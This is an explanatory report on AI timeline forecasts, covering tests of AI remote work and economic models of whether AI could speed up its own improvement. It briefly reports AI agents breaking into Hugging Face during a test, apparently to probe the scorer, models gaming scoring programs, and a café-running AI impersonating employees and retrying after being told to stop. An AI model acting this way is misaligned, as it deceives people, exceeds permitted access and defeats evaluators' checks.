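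## What have the tests of 2025 and 2026 shown about AI doing remote work?

Besiroglu had told Patel he would change his mind if AI finished an unfamiliar video game, completed long tasks in many fields besides software, or earned OpenAI about $500 billion a year. By late 2026, AI could solve small unfamiliar games, was completing long tasks mostly in software, and was earning OpenAI about a seventh of that sum.

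Revenue is the easiest of these to check. Axios (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. If revenue tripled every year from there, it would pass $500 billion in mid-2028. But as Erdil remarked in 2025, people spend trillions of dollars on oil, so high spending on AI does not show that it is about to transform the economy. The growth still favors the AI 2027 authors, because it has been much faster than Erdil expected, but it is weak evidence about which jobs AI can do from start to finish.

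### Games nobody has explained

Erdil pointed out that most new games are not very difficult for people. The closest published test of AI on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small, abstract games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

People can solve every game in the set, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test launched, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

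The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, is the same for every company's model. Its Provider Adapter harness, which gave 99.9%, let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model has in view while it works. The Next Web (2026) was sceptical of the higher score in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is fair when comparing models, and 62.7% is the better figure for that purpose. But an employer would use whatever software made the model work best, so the higher score also matters for remote work if those features help outside small games.

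Either score is a very large gain in six months, and it counts against the view that learning an unfamiliar environment would take many more years. Erdil objected that *StarCraft* is too narrow to show general ability because it is one game, but that objection is weaker here because every game has its own rules. But Besiroglu's test is a typical commercial game, which lasts many hours and has moving pictures, a story and goals that depend on what the player did much earlier. He chose it because it requires several of the missing abilities at once, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only some of them.

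### What a time horizon measures

METR now bases its time horizons, the best-known evidence on long tasks, on more than a hundred software tasks. It runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. The curve can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

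In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is 1, and the model would complete 90% of tasks that take a person an hour and three-quarters, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take ten minutes. These numbers are rough because they are near the limit of what METR could measure, but they show how much a forecast depends on the success rate an employer needs.

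The failures at a 50% success rate are also unevenly spread across tasks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence, 80,000 Hours Podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) gives METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Trying again helps with the tasks that a model sometimes completes, but a company still needs a person for the ones it never completes.

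Wiblin adds that the people METR timed were new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might need much less time, perhaps a tenth in some cases. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could then take two hours for the employee the AI is supposed to replace.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks it was then using included too few long ones. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

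Measurement choices that barely affect short horizons can change long ones considerably. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change of tasks alone made progress look faster. Two months later, METR reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

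Another problem is that a model may cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Its measured horizon is higher if that counts as a success than if it counts as a failure, and there are so few long tasks that a handful of such decisions can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. When agents like these score highly, somebody needs to check how they did it.

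The trend remains despite all this. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. A year later the horizon had reached 4 hours, which is four doublings at about three months each. They had assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and even in the accelerating version of their model, four doublings took more than 15 months. Part of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks, but on this measure AI has improved at least as fast as their model assumed.

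The AI 2027 scenario itself was further ahead of events. Its published curve had AI doing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer tasks, some of them more open-ended, and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main result, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

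### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentile estimates were 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent speedup was real.

She withdrew the forecast within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long. METR had 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. She guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

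If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the outcome in November lies between her two forecasts. It is 1.7 times her January median, at the upper end of her range at the time, and her revised guess is at least 2.5 times the outcome. The comparison is loose, because METR's newer tasks are more open-ended than those she had in mind and the year still had some weeks left. Still, she seems to have trusted the slow long-run trend too much in January, and may then have overreacted to a single model.

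Her reason for expecting more than 100 hours applies to any long project. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month of work, and projects that take many people years are always divided. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces.

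Cotra thought this only partly answered Erdil's complaint that a job is harder than the tasks inside it. People on a team rely on a shared sense of the whole project that they never write down, and she guessed that dividing six months of work clearly enough for workers without that sense could take two months. She still expected the method to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, but made no such claim about other kinds of work.

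### Easy to check or hard to check

Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and do not need new ideas. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and Redwood had expected a horizon only four times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, it estimated that the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same models' horizon was therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the first kind of task as on the second.

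Redwood Research tried agents on two projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years. With little help, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. Because they could test and fix their own work, they could usually recover from bad decisions. Redwood also gave an agent an AI research problem that was easy to check, but on which people had already made most of the obvious improvements. The agent made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at deciding which ideas were worth pursuing.

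OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at real work done by the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

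| Software work | Date | Length at which AI succeeds about half the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, no new ideas needed | March 2026 | One month to several years | Redwood Research |
| METR's tasks | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Planned Obsolescence |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | October 2026 | Two to four hours (46% success) | OpenAI |

The lowest figure is also the most recent, so the gap between the rows is probably even wider than it looks.

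Naam draws a stronger conclusion from similar data. He finds an 80% success horizon of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for vague requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were around nine hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

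Naam's figure and OpenAI's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the time horizon by a factor of four on METR's curve for Mythos Preview and by a factor of roughly ten on OpenAI's real work. Agents doing that work finish many long tasks but fail at many short ones, which suggests that a real task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

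This favors Erdil, who said in 2025 that METR's tasks were unlike real research. The AI 2027 authors have a partial answer. Naam acknowledges that they expected benchmark times to overstate real ability, and Lifland required a ten-year horizon for a superhuman coder partly to allow for this. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real ability would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest pace. If it keeps widening, as Naam believes, no fixed allowance will be enough.

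### Paid projects and whole jobs

Almost all the tests described so far cover software work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) cautioned that the agents of that spring could not reliably do even low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as if it showed that AI is about to replace a large share of office workers. Results from tests of other occupations vary widely depending on how much of the job the tests include.

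GDPval, an OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations, from real estate broker to financial adviser. People with at least 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, which are specific and clearly explained. Wiblin reports that the best models did better than the professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By mid-2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The graders were people in 2025 and AI in 2026, which could explain part of the rise. Wiblin notes, however, that less than a year earlier the AI graders had still preferred the human answers.

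*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each agent got the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Only a month earlier, models were winning 40% of the comparisons in GDPval, which also used work that professionals do at a computer.

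The difference is mostly in what the agent had to deliver. In a GDPval task, someone has already decided what the output should be. A freelance architect has to produce drawings, a model and images that agree with one another, and one unusable file can make the whole project fail. The index also counts a nearly finished project as a failure, so it is a good measure of whether a client could do without the freelancer but not of how much of the freelancer's time an AI could save. The 2.5% score fits Erdil's view very well. Someone with a shorter timeline can answer that the agents tested were from 2025, before the jump in reliability at the end of that year, and that an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly as the last few faults disappear.

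A newer test, AA-Briefcase, suggests that the problem remained after that jump. It gives a model about a month of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy, with thousands of disorganized files and colleagues who want different things. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 models did many of the individual parts well, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time.

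### Running a business

Some experiments leave the AI to decide what needs doing. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Models ended with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the benchmark's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The comparison is not quite fair to some recent models, which earn less because their developers trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics. Wiblin says the models' main weakness is that they do not step back to work out how to make the most money.

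Andon Labs has also run experiments that put AI in charge of real businesses. In Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona opened a café, hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it had made up. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It sometimes missed the ordering deadline, which left the café without coffee or food.

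In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. It took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent, though some of the spending was presumably the cost of opening. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Many new cafés and shops with human managers lose money too, and an AI could not have run either business a few years earlier. But the AI managers made their mistakes in the parts of the job that Erdil had stressed, such as keeping track of routine duties and noticing that a plan made no sense.

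METR's November results are similar. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are a small sample of work that requires judgment, chosen because they bear on AI research, but in the same update METR found models doing a week of software work.

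The dates in dispute depend most on whether AI is improving more slowly at messy work than at work that is easy to check. Redwood Research thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent. Wiblin says nobody can measure the two on the same scale, and he is right that a tenfold gain in vending machine profits cannot be compared with three more doublings of a time horizon. He would change his mind considerably if the shops began to make a profit against human competitors, which is a cheaper and clearer test than most benchmarks. OpenAI's figures are the best evidence that AI is improving quickly at messy work too, since success on the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But those tasks belong to the occupation that AI companies have tried hardest to automate.

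## Are the returns to software research high enough for AI to speed up its own improvement?

Agents that can finish a week of software work can help an AI company improve its own AI. Each improvement could speed up the next, as the AI 2027 authors expect, or progress could speed up briefly and then slow as the easy improvements run out. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but further improvements become harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. People who disagree about AI now use it to estimate whether AI research could speed itself up.

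### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers of a given quality a company can run on its chips, and let L be the amount of research labor working to improve it. In the model,

growth rate of S = θ × L^λ ÷ S^β,

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

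While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to S, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger.

Forecasters combine the two exponents into the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1. They can try to measure r today, while people still do most of the research. When research effort has grown steadily for long enough, software efficiency grows r times as fast, so r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

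Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) = 0.87 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 30 days, 26 days, 23 days and so on, and even an infinite number of them would take only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 months. In the model, software therefore becomes infinitely efficient by that date. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so there is no such date, but the first year would still bring about seven doublings, a gain of more than a hundredfold.

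Software efficiency can't grow without limit. After 50 doublings at r = 1.2, the software would be about 10¹⁵ times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would take about 40 minutes, far too little time to train a new model. Matching a top human expert must also take some minimum amount of computing. In practice, an r above 1 means progress accelerates until it reaches a limit the model leaves out.

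### Chess and four other kinds of software

Two of Mechanize's future founders helped produce the estimates that most people in this debate start from. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) looked for kinds of software with records of both progress and effort. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, had the best records. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day on a shared platform.

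They estimated r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1. They also tried dividing the growth in efficiency (55% a year) by the growth in tests (23% a year), which gave 2.4, nearly three times as high. This shortcut works only once efficiency has settled into growing r times as fast as effort. If a program starts with many easy improvements left, its efficiency will grow faster than that for a while.

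For the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. They started with a deliberately wide range for r, probably between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it using the average rate. The table gives their results. The chess range is calculated from the standard error.

| Software | What became more efficient | r | 90% range |
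|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Computing time for equally strong play | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Computer vision | Compute to train a model | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice a model needs | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Solving time | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Solving time | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

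Only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the data behind it are very crude. Erdil and colleagues relied on a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gave chess the most weight because it had the best data. Epoch AI considered it very plausible that r is above 1 for software in general, but did not think the data were strong evidence for a software-only singularity. Software and hardware had improved at similar rates, so better hardware may have made many of the software ideas possible. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also measure training efficiency, while the model depends on how many AI researchers a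 chip can run, which more efficient training does not directly increase. Epoch AI thought accelerating growth looked likely if AI automated research while the supply of compute also grew.

### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew a more confident conclusion from much of the same evidence. They preferred evidence from computer vision to evidence from chess because computer vision is closer to modern AI. They estimated r at about 1 to 4 under recent conditions and about 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware, and they considered a software intelligence explosion at least decently likely if nobody acted to prevent it.

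Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made the adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Step | r after it |
|---|---|
| Start with the estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI smarter (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
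| Researchers cannot move on to ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is needed because the computer vision estimate measures gains in training efficiency. If a company can train a model with half the compute, it can instead train a better model with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden asked how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as the better one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

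The result depends more on the adjustments than on the starting data. Without the doubling for smarter AI, the same calculation gives 0.6, and without either upward adjustment it gives about 0.4. Starting from the chess estimate instead of the vision estimate gives about 0.7. The upward adjustments make sense because AI has clearly become smarter as well as cheaper to run, but nobody has measured their size well enough to tell whether the result is above or below 1.

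Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of their median to three times it. They spread the probability evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, so the probability that r is above 1 is ln(3.6) ÷ ln(9), or 58%. Their roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research therefore follows directly from the range they chose.

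Epoch AI and Forethought therefore disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI asked whether the data were strong evidence for an explosion. Eth and Davidson asked whether an explosion was likely enough for governments and companies to prepare for. Someone who thinks the chance is about 50% could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives about that chance in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*. He estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while research labor, after an allowance for duplicated work, grows 1.6-fold. The more of that improvement came from hardware, which grows fourfold a year, the lower the returns to labor.

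Erdil's 10% is much lower partly because it was for a tenfold speed-up within a decade. That requires both a high enough r and AI taking over most of the research by the mid-2030s.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden also estimated the size of an explosion. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, without adding compute. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested that software would then improve 10 to 28 times as fast as it does now. They chose a more cautious median estimate of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

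They also had to estimate how far software could improve before reaching a limit. Like Besiroglu, they put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of about four factors of ten, or between two and six given the uncertainty. They added another four to ten because human learning is far from ideal. For instance, an AI researcher spends only a small part of life studying anything relevant to AI. In total, they estimated that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, which is much more than anyone has seen. The largest gain in training efficiency they cite is two factors of ten in three years.

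In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, which is nearly two factors of ten of improvement at their median estimate. Progress also accelerates slowly before then. How quickly the doublings speed up depends on λ as well as r, and their effective λ is only 0.3 because they allow for duplicated work and for the compute that research needs. At first, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, compared with 13% in the simple example above.

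Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of ordinary AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The first estimate depends more on the initial speed-up than on r. Software accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, so if software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring about four years of ordinary AI progress without any further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would require a much larger initial speed-up or a long period of acceleration.

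Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation puts the AI 2027 authors toward the fast end, with about a 20% chance that a software explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario. At the other end, they report that Erdil and Barnett doubted a software explosion could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden expected it to last for several factors of ten, though in their median estimate progress accelerates for less than two of them.

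Training time could slow this down. The largest models take months to train, and a new generation of AI researchers cannot start work until its training ends. Eth and Davidson expected this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could train its next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden's results changed little when they added retraining to their model. But both papers assume that training can keep getting shorter, and companies have usually used efficiency gains to build better models.

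### What the estimates may be miscounting

An estimate of r is too high if it understates how fast research effort has grown. Erdil and colleagues considered the choice of a measure of research effort largely intractable. For chess, they could have counted the people working on leading chess engines or on all game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller number. They counted tests instead, which are closer to experiments than to researchers' time, and experiments need computers as well as people.

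The chosen measure may also have little to do with progress. When Erdil and colleagues applied their method to productivity in the whole US economy, they got an r of about 0.25. But the number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three data points for telling λ and β apart. By the usual statistical standards, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect. They could rule this out for chess, but cautioned that a few more controls might overturn the result.

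Some innovations improve efficiency only at a large scale. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI discusses evidence of this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes produced a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

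This matters because compute grew enormously during those years, so researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale, which they could not do on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by a little under half for this reason. Counting only the gains that work at any scale would reduce it by closer to nine-tenths, to about 0.1. That is probably too low, because a company's fixed stock of chips would still be very large and its human researchers would not have found every method that works at that scale, though nobody knows how many would be left.

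Most of these estimates count everything except compute as "software", so better data can also look like better algorithms. Suppose an AI company pays thousands of outside experts to write training tasks, and its next model reaches the same score with half the compute. The usual calculation counts this as a doubling of efficiency but leaves the experts out of the research effort, so it overestimates r. Automated researchers could repeat the gain only if they could produce equally good data themselves. AI 2027 predicts that they will, while Mechanize's founders built their company on the view that good training tasks are scarce.

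Anson Ho, who had worked on the 2024 estimates with Erdil and Besiroglu, and Parker Whitfill concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the available data could not settle the question. They estimated r for language models at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, but the estimate falls below 1 if software progress also needs research compute as an input. They suggested that researchers test directly how much of software progress comes from data.

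### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Jones's model describes research labor with a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In his model, AI can do only some of the tasks in AI research, and people do the rest. He calls the share of tasks AI can do its capability, and the amount of research it does on them per unit of compute its efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the speed of the whole project. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both.

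Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency (r) at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He compares efficiency, which he estimates grows 2.5-fold a year, with research staff at leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. His figure for efficiency growth combines four published estimates, which the table lists with the r that each would imply on its own.

| What became cheaper | Gain per year | Implied r |
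|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Only the top row measures the cost of running AI researchers, which is the input the model requires. It relies on the prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its range runs from 1.5-fold to nearly 7-fold a year.

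The same shortcut, dividing two growth rates, was badly wrong for chess. The true r could be higher than 1.07, because laboratories have hired at this pace only since late 2022 and the new staff may not yet have had their full effect. It could also be lower, if language models still had many easy improvements left during those years.

The returns for capability look much safer at 3.45, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli based this estimate on METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that tasks in AI research have the same spread of lengths as METR's 96 tasks. Under those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But on OpenAI's own research, AI has a much shorter horizon and fails at many short tasks. METR also did not choose its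 tasks to match the mix of work inside an AI company. The real returns for capability could be well below 3.45, so Tadepalli may be wrong to conclude that efficiency is the main obstacle.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Lifland's condition for research taste, which is closely related to r > 1, held in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. These figures are fairly close to Greenblatt's 50% and Davidson and Houlden's 60%. The similarity is weak evidence for any of them, because the models share some of their data and their central estimates are all near 1, so almost any wide range would put roughly half of the outcomes on each side of 1.

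Tadepalli's model is a poor test of the AI 2027 scenario in particular, for two reasons. In the model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, whereas AI 2027 forecasts that AI will take over all of them. If it did, the condition for capability would no longer matter and the outcome would depend on efficiency alone. Tadepalli also treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at choosing experiments. His data on the cost of reaching a fixed score would mostly miss that kind of improvement, which is the main source of acceleration in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

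The most useful new evidence would be a better measure of how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest. AI companies know what their own models cost to run, so they could measure this rate far better than outsiders can from prices. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, an experiment that only a company with many researchers and chips could run on a large scale.

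## Would limited computing power stop AI from speeding up its own improvement?

Most estimates of r measure how software improves when research labor grows, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of researchers multiplied while the stock of chips stayed fixed, and the extra researchers soon had no chips for experiments, progress would stop accelerating even with r above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is likely. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks it would probably happen late, if at all.

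### A ceiling on the pace of research

Both sides argue about this with a formula that economists use for output made from two inputs:

pace of software progress = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labor, with both set to 1 at today's level. The weight w describes how much compute matters now. If w is one half, 1% more compute raises the pace by about half a percent, and so does 1% more labor. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When ρ is 0 or higher, σ is at least 1, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and the fixed stock of compute limits how fast the pace can get, however much labor is added.

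Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much research labor and no more chips. Then L^ρ is 100^−0.2, or 0.40. The average of that and the 1 for compute is 0.70, and 0.70^−5 is about 6, so research goes six times as fast. With 100,000 times the labor it goes 20 times as fast. With unlimited labor the labor term shrinks to zero, leaving 0.5^−5, so research can go at most 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are.

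| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to both ρ and the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 243 if compute has a weight of one third and less than 8 if the weight is two thirds. Davidson chose equal weights because AI companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both are scarce.

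He was answering an Epoch AI post that took σ = 0.7 from a study of labor and machinery in US manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval. The post concluded that a software-only singularity would end before software became ten times as efficient, the same limit that Erdil and Barnett gave. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold limit came from, since the formula caps the speed of progress and not the total. One way to get a limit like that is to assume that improvements also become harder to find. If β is 1, as in the simplest example of the previous section, the pace halves each time software efficiency doubles. A company that starts at the ceiling of 6 times its original pace is then back to that original pace once its software is about six times as efficient.

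The fast takeoff in *AI 2027* needs a much higher ceiling. With equal weights, ρ must be above about −0.22 for a progress multiplier of 25, above −0.13 for a multiplier of 250, and above −0.09 for the 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland give for superintelligence. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, so the two larger multipliers require values above that range.

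Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion that keeps accelerating depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labor has to be above 1, so with equal weights on labor and compute, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They find that fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

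### The evidence from the history of AI

Besiroglu told Patel that software progress has usually kept pace with hardware. Ordinary software became about 30% more efficient each year, roughly matching the improvement in chips. AI software did the same until the deep learning era, then sped up just as companies began to scale up compute. He added that new algorithms and model designs come much more often from laboratories with many chips than from universities. Many of the important ones were ways of using compute more efficiently. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, allowed more computing to happen in parallel, and the Chinchilla scaling law describes how to make the best use of a given amount of training compute.

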